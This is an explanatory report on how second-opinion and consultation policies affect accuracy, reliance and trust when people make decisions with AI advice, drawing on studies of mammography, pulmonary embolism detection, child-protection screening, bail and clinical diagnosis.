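# Second opinions and disagreement in AI-assisted decisions: how consultation policies change accuracy, reliance and trust

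## What is a second-opinion policy, and how is its effect measured?

A second-opinion policy is a rule for decisions that a person makes with advice from an AI. It specifies whom the person consults, which cases call for consultation, what the person sees, and who settles a disagreement. Such rules matter because people and AIs often disagree, in tasks as different as reading medical scans, spotting fake videos and predicting rearrest, and because the person making the final decision often cannot tell which is right.

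In breast cancer screening, a radiologist may see nothing wrong in a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) from a woman without symptoms, while an AI marks the same image as suspicious. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared Google's mammography AI with the first human reader on 115,973 mammograms from five screening services of Britain's National Health Service. Counting cancers that surfaced during 39 months of follow-up, the AI caught 54.1% of cancers (its sensitivity) and the reader caught 43.7%. The AI correctly cleared 94.3% of the women without cancer (its specificity) and the reader cleared 95.2%. Because most women screened don't have cancer, these rates mean that out of every 1,000 women screened, the AI flags about 9 who have cancer and about 56 who do not. The AI's mark is therefore probably a false alarm, but a radiologist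 who ignored every such mark would miss cancers that the AI had found.

A hospital that expects disagreements like this one has four choices to make. The first is whom to ask, which could be another radiologist, another AI or nobody. The second is when to ask, which could be on every scan, at the radiologist's request, or only if something about the case looks risky. The third is what to show, since a colleague who sees the AI's mark may judge the image differently from one who sees the image alone. The fourth is who settles the disagreement. In Germany's screening programme, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes it, two radiologists read each case independently, and if either finds it suspicious, they discuss it in a conference with a head radiologist.

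In this report, the decision-maker is the person who receives advice and makes the final choice. The primary AI is the AI whose recommendation the decision-maker sees first or by default. A second opinion is any further judgement on the same case, from a person or another AI. An override is a final decision that differs from the AI's recommendation.

### The main policies

Most policies in use or under study are versions of these five:

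- With an opinion on every case, the decision-maker always sees a further judgement next to the primary AI's recommendation.
- With an opinion on request, the decision-maker sees the further judgement only after asking for it. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, tested both this policy and the previous one on volunteers who judged whether movie reviews were positive or negative.
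- Under confidence gating, the system consults a further adviser only when an estimate of confidence or risk crosses a set threshold. An early relative is the system that Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, built to offer an algorithm's advice only when it was likely to help.
- Majority aggregation takes the answer that most of several advisers give. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, studied a looser arrangement, in which people saw the separate answers of one, three or five AIs and then decided for themselves.
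- Arbitration sends a case to a further review when the first two judgements differ. In the version that Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, examined, a person and an AI judge each case separately and a second person breaks the ties.

Real systems mix them. The German programme combines an opinion on every case with a form of arbitration.

### The judge-advisor experiment

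To measure a policy's effect, researchers need to know what the decision-maker would have done without it. Long before AI advice was common, psychologists had a procedure for this called the judge-advisor system, which later work traces to *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995). A "judge" answers a question, receives an advisor's answer, and then gives a final answer. The difference between the judge's two answers is the influence of the advice.

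Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, used it with thirty students, who estimated the dates of fifteen historical events. They then saw each question again, with their own estimate and another student's beside it, and could revise. Accurate final answers earned a small bonus. Yaniv measured influence as follows:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

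The weight is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it outright. In Yaniv's sample question, about the opening of the Suez Canal, the first estimate is 1905 and the advice is 1830. A student who settled on 1885 would have moved 20 of the 75 years toward the advice, a weight of 0.27, which was also the average in the experiment. Going halfway would have been more accurate here (the canal opened in 1869) and sensible in general, because the students and their advisers were about equally accurate. Yaniv attributes the low weight to people being able to recall the reasons for their own estimate but having no access to the adviser's. Even at this weight, using the advice reduced the average error from 56 years to 45.

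A further experiment with 48 students varied how far the advice lay from the first estimate. Among the better-informed half, the weight given to advice fell from 0.33 for near advice to 0.27 for middle-distance advice and 0.17 for far advice. The less-informed half gave weights of 0.44, 0.53 and 0.49, with no clear pattern. When Yaniv generated the advice mechanically, by adding or subtracting a number of years, the weight declined with distance in both groups, though less steeply. So people discount advice that is far from their own view, and the effect is most reliable among those who know the subject. That is a little worrying for professional settings, where experts may most need advice when it sharply disagrees with their own view.

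*Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports six experiments that treated distance as a continuous scale, where Yaniv had used three categories. People gave little weight to advice that was very close to their own estimate or very far from it. When the advice was very close, they often kept their estimate but became more confident in it, so advice can have an effect even when its weight is zero. At long distances, people moved further toward the advice as the gap grew, but by a smaller fraction of the gap.

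The experimenter's description of the adviser also affects how far people move toward the advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the description suggested a low-quality adviser, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested a high-quality adviser. No other characteristic of the participants or the task, including age and gender, made a distinct difference to the overall weight.

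Experiments with AI advisers mostly keep the three steps but ask for a yes-or-no answer instead of a numerical estimate. In Tsuchiya and Baba's study, for instance, a participant reads a profile, guesses whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year, sees one or more AI predictions with explanations, and guesses again. The participant either keeps the first answer or switches, and can't move part of the way toward the advice. Because one of the two answers is right, researchers can count good and bad switches separately.

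### Ten thousand cases

Suppose a person and an AI each judge the same 10,000 yes-or-no cases. Working alone, the person is right on 80% of them and the AI on 90%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the cases the AI gets wrong are no harder than average for the person. Both are then right on 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the cases, and the other combinations can be calculated the same way.

| Person's first answer | AI's answer | Cases |
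|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 7,200 |
| Wrong | Right | 1,800 |
| Right | Wrong | 800 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 200 |

The person and the AI disagree on 2,600 cases, and the AI is right in 69% of these. A decision-maker who always follows the AI gets 9,000 cases right, while one who could settle every disagreement correctly would get 9,800. A policy that seeks a second opinion only after a disagreement cannot correct the remaining 200, because the person and the AI give the same wrong answer.

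Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer and detecting deepfakes. People and AI disagreed in about a third of the cases. People switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and their first answer was wrong, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong.

Applying those two rates to the table gives the person's final accuracy, assuming that nobody abandons an answer on which both agree. In the 1,800 cases where only the AI is right, the person accepts the correction in 612 and refuses it in 1,188. In the 800 cases where only the person is right, they keep their answer in 640 and give it up in 160. Together with the 7,200 cases where both are right, that makes 7,200 + 612 + 640 = 8,452 right answers. The advice raises the person's accuracy from 80% to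 about 85%, still well short of the 90% that the AI reaches alone.

### Four measures of reliance

Lu and colleagues use the older and simpler pair of measures. Over-reliance is the share of the AI's wrong recommendations that people follow, and under-reliance is the share of its correct recommendations that they reject.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a narrower pair of measures based only on disagreements between the person and the AI. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, out of those where the person was first wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share in which the person kept their answer, out of those where the person was first right and the AI was wrong. Higher is better for both.

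| Measure | Count in the example | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 160 + 200 = 360 | 1,000 | 36% |
| Under-reliance | 1,188 | 9,000 | 13% |
| RAIR | 612 | 1,800 | 34% |
| RSR | 640 | 800 | 80% |

The two pairs describe the same behaviour but leave very different impressions. Under-reliance looks mild at 13% because in 7,200 of the 9,000 cases behind that figure, the person already had the answer. In the cases where the advice could have helped, the person rejected it two times out of three. The over-reliance figure overstates the problem, since the person would have made 200 of its 360 errors without any AI. Schemmer and colleagues argue that it also matters ethically whether an AI talks a physician out of a correct diagnosis or confirms a mistaken one.

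A raw count of overrides is even less useful, because it doesn't separate correct overrides from mistaken ones. In the example, the decision-maker overrides the AI on 1,828 cases, or 18%, and is right to do so in only 640 of them.

RAIR and RSR have the further advantage that they translate directly into accuracy. In the example:

right answers = 7,200 + 1,800 × RAIR + 800 × RSR

A decision-maker who never gives up a right answer (an RSR of 100%) must therefore accept 1,000 of the AI's 1,800 corrections, a RAIR of 56%, to equal the AI. At the 80% RSR in Berger and colleagues' data, the required RAIR rises to 64%. Beating the person's unaided score at that RSR takes a RAIR of only 9%, so advice from a good AI can improve people's decisions but still leave them less accurate than the AI's. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance "appropriate" only when the person with the AI outperforms both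 the person alone and the AI alone.

RAIR and RSR have to be read together, because someone who never switches has a perfect RSR and a RAIR of zero. Anyone who switches at a fixed rate, whether or not the AI is right, will have a RAIR and an RSR that add up to 100%. Schemmer and colleagues' experiment comes close to this. Two hundred online participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and the researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half. Without explanations from the AI, RAIR was about 30% and RSR about 72%. Participants therefore switched in about 30% of disagreements when the AI was right and about 28% when it was wrong, which suggests they could barely tell the difference, although Schemmer and colleagues take the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. In Berger and colleagues' data the rates are 34% and 20%, which shows some ability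 to tell good advice from bad, though not much.

None of these measures captures trust, which is an attitude that researchers usually ask about in a questionnaire. Reliance is something a person does, and either can change without the other. When Schemmer and colleagues added explanations to the AI's advice, RAIR rose from 30% to 39% while the average trust rating stayed at about 4.4 on a seven-point scale.

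### Why the first answer has to be on record

When a person's final answer is correct and matches the AI's, the person either had that answer from the start (7,200 cases in the example) or got it from the AI (612 cases). Researchers can tell these cases apart only if they recorded the person's first answer. Without it, they can't calculate RAIR or RSR, but they can still calculate over-reliance and under-reliance, which require only the AI's answer, the final answer and the correct answer.

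RAIR and RSR require people's first answers, given before they see the AI's recommendation, but many workplaces show the recommendation straight away. Lu and colleagues wanted to study that situation, so they did not collect first answers and could not use either measure. They also object in principle that both measures leave out people who agree with the AI at first and then change their answer, which may show deep distrust of it. Schemmer and colleagues reply, in effect, that reliance is undefined when the first answer matches the AI's, because if the final answer is also the same, no one can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves.

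Researchers have not agreed on one pair of measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which ten took the older approach, ten took Schemmer and colleagues', and two used a third scheme that labels all eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer by whether the AI's influence did good or harm. Twenty of the 22 collected a first answer at least in part, and twenty used lay participants, often crowd workers on tasks outside their expertise. The best-measured evidence on reliance therefore comes mostly from lay people who answer before they see the AI's answer. A radiologist who sees the AI's mark from the start, by contrast, is an expert and gives no first answer without the AI.

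### The independence assumption

The 10,000-case table depends on the assumption that the person and the AI make mistakes independently, which is often false in real data. Berger and colleagues simulated calling in a second person whenever the first person and the AI disagreed. The second person was right in 71% of the disagreements where the AI was right, but in only 47% of those where the AI was wrong. If errors were independent, the two rates would be equal. Cases that an AI gets wrong tend to be hard for people too, a pattern called correlated errors.

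The table changes if more of the errors overlap. Say the person is still right in 80% of cases and the AI in 90%, but 600 of the AI's 1,000 mistakes, instead of 200, fall on cases the person also gets wrong. Both are then right on 7,600 cases, only the AI on 1,400, only the person on 400, and neither on 600. Disagreements drop from 2,600 to 1,800, and the AI is right in 78% of them. The shared errors, which can't be detected through disagreement, triple, and even someone who resolved every disagreement correctly would get no more than 94% of the cases right.

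## What do people do when an AI disagrees with them?

### When does overriding pay?

In the 10,000-case example with independent errors, the AI is right in 69% of the 2,600 disagreements, so a person who always defers to it is also right in 69% of them. Someone who sometimes overrides the AI does better only if they pick the right side in more than 69% of disagreements. To do that, they need some sense of which disagreements the AI has got wrong, because being right on 80% of all cases, as the person in the example is, is not enough.

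The break-even rate depends on how good each of the two is alone. If the person is right with probability p, the AI is right with probability a, and their errors are independent, then

odds that the AI is right in a disagreement = [a / (1 − a)] / [p / (1 − p)]

An AI that is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1, and a person who is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1. Dividing the AI's odds by the person's gives odds of 2.25 to 1, which is the 69% above.

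| Person alone | AI alone | Disagreements per 10,000 cases | Share in which the AI is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | 3,400 | 79% |
| 80% | 90% | 2,600 | 69% |
| 90% | 90% | 1,800 | 50% |
| 95% | 90% | 1,400 | 32% |
| 80% | 95% | 2,300 | 83% |
| 80% | 99% | 2,060 | 96% |

The share of disagreements a person must judge correctly for overriding to be worthwhile rises steeply as the AI improves. If the AI's accuracy goes from 90% to 99% and the person's own ability stays the same, that share rises to 96%. When the person and the AI are equally accurate, anything above 50% helps. A person who is right 95% of the time should ignore the 90% AI by default, because doing so settles 68% of disagreements correctly, and any policy of listening to the AI has to beat that.

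Shared errors also change the break-even rate. Without the independence assumption, the odds that the AI is right in a disagreement are the person's error rate minus the shared error rate, divided by the AI's error rate minus the shared error rate. With 600 shared errors in 10,000 cases, the odds are (2,000 − 600) / (1,000 − 600), or 3.5 to 1, and the break-even rate rises to 78%.

On yes-or-no questions, the same test can be put more simply. An override gains a right answer when the AI is wrong and loses one when the AI is right, so overriding pays only if more than half of the overrides are right. At the switching rates that Berger and colleagues found, the person in the example makes 640 good overrides and 1,188 bad ones, a net loss of 548 answers compared with following the AI throughout. To come out ahead, the person would have to be much more selective:

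override rate when the AI is wrong / override rate when the AI is right > odds that the AI is right

Both rates here are shares of disagreements. The example requires a ratio above 2.25, but the ratio in Berger and colleagues' data is about 1.2 (80% / 66%).

### Advice with planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2026) planted errors in AI advice to test whether physicians could recognise them. The randomised trial included 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI and evaluating its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians had access to error-free recommendations. For the other half, the recommendations for three of the six cases contained errors.

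*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one case involving a 55-year-old woman with drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and antibodies associated with the muscle disease myasthenia gravis. The altered recommendation gave a different diagnosis, amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, and cited a test result the physicians had never received.

Physicians offered error-free AI advice averaged 84.9% on a diagnostic reasoning score, compared with 73.3% for those offered flawed advice. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%. Consulting the AI was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Since only half of the second group's cases contained errors, the errors probably reduced first-choice accuracy in those cases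 by about 29 percentage points, twice the average difference between the groups.

Qazi and colleagues attribute the loss to automation bias, the uncritical acceptance of a machine's output. Automation bias may not explain all of it. The trial had no group working without AI, so the gap combines the harm from bad advice with the benefit the control group got from good advice. A physician who spotted all three errors would still have had less help than one in the control group.

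In a 2023 *JAMA* study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, 457 American clinicians evaluated cases of acute respiratory failure. Bihorac reports that when the clinicians saw systematically biased AI predictions, their accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below their unaided baseline. Showing them which areas of the chest X-ray the model had used did little to restore their accuracy.

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave participants 60 chances to notice an AI's errors, compared with the single chance a physician gets in a written case. They ran two experiments on a survey platform, with 105 and 118 participants who reported working as doctors. Each participant saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. For each patient,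 the participant decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

In the first experiment, the drug raised the chance of recovery from 20% to 70% for everyone. The doctors gave it to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. At those rates, about 65% of the first group and 48% of the second would recover, a gap due entirely to the label. The doctors then rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. Their ratings averaged 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct rating for both was 50. In the second experiment, the drug had no effect, since 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors still gave it to 78% of the first group and 37% of the second, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2, when the correct rating was zero.

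One problem is that following a label leaves few chances to test it. The average doctor in the first experiment withheld the drug from only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, and so had few untreated patients to compare with the treated ones. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in the general public, so medical training seems to have offered little protection. But the doctors had no symptoms, scans or patient histories to apply their training to, and nobody told them whether the AI had been tested.

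Experience may help more when the case contains information people can reason from. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which physicians' diagnostic accuracy held steady even when bad AI advice came with a convincing rationale. Medical students given the same task deferred more to the wrong advice.

The planted-error trials measure how much harm a wrong recommendation does, but the harm in ordinary use also depends on how often recommendations are wrong. A rough calculation from Qazi and colleagues' trial suggests that a flawed recommendation lowers accuracy by 29 points. If one case in twenty had a flawed recommendation, average accuracy would fall by about 1.5 points. The true loss could be larger, because people may check less carefully when errors are rare.

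### Radiologists and an AI for lung clots

Hospital records show what professionals do over years of real cases, but they usually lack a reliable answer about who was right. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) follows the introduction of an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot blocking the arteries of the lungs. When the AI detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and displays an alert with the suspicious region marked. The study covers 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists in one hospital system. Slightly more than half of the scans came after the AI was introduced.

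Radiologists diagnosed a clot in 84% of the scans where the AI flagged one, and agreed with the AI in 97% of the scans where it found none. They disagreed with flags at a much higher rate, but flags were much rarer, so the two kinds of disagreement were about equally common. Radiologists rejected a flag on 1.7% of all scans and reported a clot the AI had not detected on 1.6%.

It makes sense to doubt the AI's flags somewhat more than its all-clears. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite pooled estimates of 88% sensitivity and 86% specificity for this kind of AI. If 100 of every 1,000 scans show a clot, such an AI correctly flags 88 and wrongly flags 126, so a flag is right only 41% of the time, while an all-clear is right more than 98% of the time. The hospital system's AI must have raised far fewer false alarms, because it flagged only about 107 scans per 1,000. Even so, its flags were probably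 less reliable than its all-clears. A single break-even rate for all disagreements can therefore mislead, and it is better to calculate separate rates for flags and all-clears.

Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's flags in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly stabilised. They disagreed with 2% to 3% of its all-clears throughout. The researchers suggest that radiologists may have rejected fewer flags over time because they learned from experience that the flags were usually right, because they stopped scrutinising them, or because the hospital's incentives and worries about liability encouraged agreement. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. Patient mortality and the share of scans on which radiologists diagnosed a clot hardly changed after the AI was introduced.

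The drop was an improvement only if enough of the additional 18 flags in every 100 that radiologists came to accept were real clots. If a missed clot and a false alarm were equally harmful, more than half would have to be real. But a missed clot is worse, since more than 30% of patients with an untreated embolism die, compared with fewer than 10% of those who receive appropriate treatment. If missing a clot is c times as harmful as a false alarm, a radiologist should reject a flag only when the chance of a clot is below 1 / (1 + c). If c is 9, the threshold is 10%, so accepting the additional flags could be right even if most were false.

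Radiologists differed widely in how often they rejected the AI's flags. The median radiologist's rejection rate fell from about 20% to zero. At the 95th percentile, the rate fell from about 65% at the start to 30% by year two, then rose to about 50% by year five. Some of this spread must be chance, because the quarter of radiologists with the fewest scans read a median of seven, which would include about one flag. Women rejected 11.6% of flags and men 18.0%, while years of experience made no clear difference.

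The software also recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over the AI's evidence before signing their reports. The groups that did this least and most often each rejected about 19% of flags, compared with 9% in the group that did it second most often. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that these similar rejection rates had different causes, with the least engaged radiologists bypassing the AI and the most engaged checking it closely and finding reasons to disagree.

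Follow-up scans are only weak evidence of who was right, because clots can clear with treatment and only 3.8% of all patients had a second scan within 30 days. Among the patients who did after a radiologist had diagnosed a clot and the AI had found none, 54% had a second scan on which both found nothing, which might suggest the radiologist had been wrong the first time. But even when both had originally found a clot, they agreed on a clot again in only 36% of second scans.

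### Do people override more when the AI is wrong?

People usually reject incorrect advice more often than correct advice, though often not by enough to justify the overrides. In Berger and colleagues' data, the ratio of the two rejection rates was 1.2, which would justify the overrides only if the AI were right in fewer than 55% of disagreements. In an online experiment reported in *Misplaced Trust* (2020), participants identified animals and compared crowds with the help of recommendations. They rejected 28.7% of the incorrect recommendations and 9.5% of the correct ones, a ratio of 3.

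This higher ratio doesn't mean that the participants were more discerning, because it counts all recommendations, including the many correct ones that people would have agreed with anyway. On that basis, the person in the 10,000-case example has a ratio of almost 5. The ratio people must exceed for overriding to improve accuracy is also higher, because it is now the AI's overall odds of being right, which are 9 to 1 for an AI that is 90% accurate. At a ratio of 3, overriding improves accuracy only if the AI is less than about 75% accurate, even if people always find the right answer after rejecting a wrong one.

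Participants also caught odd mistakes more often than plausible ones. For the animals, they rejected 28.4% of the wrong recommendations that the researchers had classed as abnormal and 15.4% of the other wrong ones.

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided a rare test outside the laboratory. Workers at the county's child-protection hotline decide which reports of possible maltreatment to investigate. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has shown them a score from 1 to 20 that estimates a child's risk from administrative records. The highest-risk cases were labelled "mandatory", although workers could decline to investigate them if a supervisor approved. For a time, the software miscalculated some of its inputs and so displayed incorrect scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores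 with the correct ones.

Workers overrode the tool by not investigating 34% of all the cases labelled mandatory and 43% of those labelled by mistake, a real but modest difference. They did better when the score was too low. Among cases with displayed scores from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose risk the tool had underestimated and around 30% of the rest. After investigation, the agency opened a case for more than half of the underestimated group, compared with 15% of the others.

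This is good evidence that experienced staff can catch a malfunction, but weaker evidence that they can catch an ordinary prediction error. A score counted as wrong here if it differed from the model's intended output, which can itself be wrong. The workers also had an unusual advantage because they could look up the family's records themselves, including information that the faulty software had left out of the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the staff had learned to read those records before the tool existed, and ask whether later recruits would do as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), also about a child-abuse hotline, gives some reason for concern, since less experienced workers' decisions tracked the score more closely than those of colleagues who had worked without it.

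Later research on the Allegheny tool is fairly encouraging about the system as a whole. Supervisors regularly override the tool's default decisions, according to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), a report from the county's own human services department. In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) compared almost 80,000 reports from before and after the tool was introduced. The 11-percentage-point gap between investigation rates for Black and White children shrank by about 3 points. Unnecessary investigations and missed cases, both judged by whether a child was later removed from home, became less common for both groups. These results cover the tool, the defaults and the overrides together, so they don't establish that the overrides themselves helped.

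*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) provides stronger evidence that human discretion can help. In a randomised trial covering 4,681 cases at another American child-protection agency, teams of about five workers could consult a similar risk score for some families but not others, and were free to ignore it. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children in the group with the score, although the overall number of investigations did not change.

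Workers given the score did not investigate more of the children it rated as high-risk. Notes from their discussions suggest that the score drew their attention to information it did not include, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances. Advice can therefore improve decisions even when people do not follow it more often. Measures of switching and overriding would miss this benefit. Grimon and Mills also estimate that workers given the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone. They had to model that comparison because letting the algorithm decide alone was neither legal nor practical.

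### What an override rate leaves out

Suppose an AI answers 9,000 of 10,000 cases correctly, and two people would each answer 8,000 correctly on their own. Each person overrides the AI on 1,300 cases, a rate of 13%. The first overrides it on all 800 cases where only the person is right and on 500 where only the AI is right, and finishes with 9,300 correct answers. The second overrides it correctly on 200 cases and wrongly on 1,100, and finishes with 8,100, which is worse than the AI alone and only slightly better than the person alone.

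Bail decisions are close to a real-world example of people responding to an AI that disagrees with them. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, where an algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant before trial. The judges detained 12% of the defendants the algorithm recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. Overall, they overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases.

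Two problems make these overrides hard to evaluate. A judge may depart from the algorithm because he or she disagrees about who is risky, or prefers to release more or fewer people. If a judge detains someone, nobody can observe whether that person would have missed court or committed a crime.

Angelova and colleagues dealt with the first problem by holding the release rate fixed. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. They dealt with the second by using the court's practice of assigning cases to judges roughly at random. Some judges release nearly everyone below a given risk score, so their cases show roughly how that whole group behaves when free. The researchers extrapolated from these cases to estimate how defendants detained by other judges would have behaved if released.

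On this comparison, the judges' discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides no better than random ones. The good and bad judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court administrator could not have identified the better judges by comparing override rates.

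The judges differed in how they used information outside the algorithm. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker ones put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after a defendant in another of their cases was arrested for a serious violent crime.

Differences in the information available and the time to use it may explain the contrast with Grimon and Mills's child-protection workers. The workers discussed each family as a team and could bring in details that the score left out. The judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, and the hearing generally lasted less than five minutes. But this compares only two places, and the studies measured success differently.

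Override rates also change for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before an election, judges seeking another term were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Afterwards they returned to their usual behavior, and misconduct rates changed little. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an explicit recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, apparently because they changed the consequences judges faced for certain decisions.

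A useful record of overrides would therefore include the direction of each one and, wherever possible, what happened afterwards. Outcomes are hard to record because the decision often determines which ones can be observed. If a judge releases a defendant against the algorithm's advice, a new arrest will show that the release was a mistake, but no one can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Allegheny's hotline workers had even less information. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that the workers did not learn the outcomes of the cases they sent for investigation or of those they turned away.

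## When and how should the other opinion be shown?

A person can deliberately override an AI only if they have a view of their own, and whether they form one depends partly on when they see the AI's answer. They can see it first, as a radiologist does when opening a scan with the suspicious regions already marked. They can answer first and then consult the AI. Or the person and the AI can work separately, with neither seeing the other's answer until both have committed to one.

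If the AI reads only the scan, asking it after the radiologist has given an opinion is as good as having the two work separately, because nothing the radiologist has written can change its output. But a doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion may paste in their own diagnosis along with the case, and the chatbot's answer may then lean towards it.

| Order | Can the AI sway the person's first answer? | Can the person sway the AI's first answer? |
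|---|---|---|
| AI first | Yes | No |
| Person first, and the AI sees their answer | No | Yes |
| Independent until compared | No | No |

### What a recorded first answer protects

The main worry about showing the AI's answer first is anchoring, which means giving too much weight to the first information one receives. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. The AI improved their performance overall, but they gave its estimate almost as much weight as their own earlier one, and time pressure increased that weight. Wrong advice overturned a correct earlier judgement at a rate of about 7%.

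Those experts always worked alone first, so the experiment doesn't compare orders. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) varied the order in a study of 278 online participants, who rated products such as a camera and a dog leash. Everyone saw an AI summary of customer reviews and four actual reviews. The summary moved attitudes by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews, and by about 0.4 when it came after them. The reviews had much the same influence in either position. Participants also underestimated the summary, which was the stronger influence in about 28% of judgements but which they ranked as more helpful than the reviews in only 16%. The study shows that order changes influence, but it can't show whether order changes accuracy, because the opinions it measured have no correct answer.

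If people record an answer before they see the advice, the advice can't anchor that answer, and others can see where the person and the AI originally disagreed. In the 10,000-case example, they initially disagree on 2,600 cases. After the person sees the advice and changes some answers, they disagree on 1,828. Of the 772 cases where the person changed their answer to match the AI's, the AI corrected a mistake in 612, and the person switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one in 160. A hospital that sends disagreements to another radiologist but keeps only final answers would not send those 160 cases for review.

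Advice can change people's confidence without changing their answers, so it also helps to record confidence, as Tsuchiya and Baba did before and after the advice.

### Trials of the two orders

Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, compared showing AI advice before and after people made their own judgment. Trainee teachers at a Chinese university read short classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Each participant in the two AI groups received good advice on six scenarios and misleading advice on six, with nothing to indicate which was which. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading advice treated the silence as a lack of engagement and recommended calling on students at random.

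With misleading advice, participants who judged first got 53.5% of the scenarios right, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the advice first. With good advice, the figures were 65.2% and 66.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants who judged first and then received misleading advice did about as well as a third group that had no AI, so recording an answer before seeing the advice seems to have prevented most of the harm.

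The benefit of judging first depends on how often the AI is wrong. On Yan's averages, judging first gains 16.2 points when the advice is misleading and loses 1 point when it is good, so it helps overall if more than about 6% of the advice is wrong. With an AI that is right nine times in ten, the average gain would be less than one point. The loss on good advice is uncertain and could be about 12 points, which is within Yan's confidence interval. In that case, judging first would help overall only if more than 40% of the advice were wrong.

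Experienced professionals can be swayed too, though perhaps less easily than trainee teachers. Columbia DBMI describes research in which both physicians and lay people deferred more to the AI when its suggestion came first. The effect on physicians was particularly strong when the suggestion came with a language model's explanation. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong AI suggestions cut even very experienced radiologists' accuracy from 82.3% to 45.5%.

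The main randomised comparison among clinicians nevertheless leans the other way. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 American physicians work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. In one group, the AI gave its diagnoses and suggested next steps before the physician answered. In the other, physicians answered first, pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and could then revise them. Both groups could see a table in which the AI compared its diagnoses with the physician's.

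Physicians averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, up from 75% before the second group saw the AI's answer. The AI alone scored 87%. The 3-point difference between the groups could be chance (confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. The AI-first group did 8.9 points better (interval about 1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the score closest to a clinical decision. It also spent slightly less time per case (631 seconds against 688), though this difference could be chance too.

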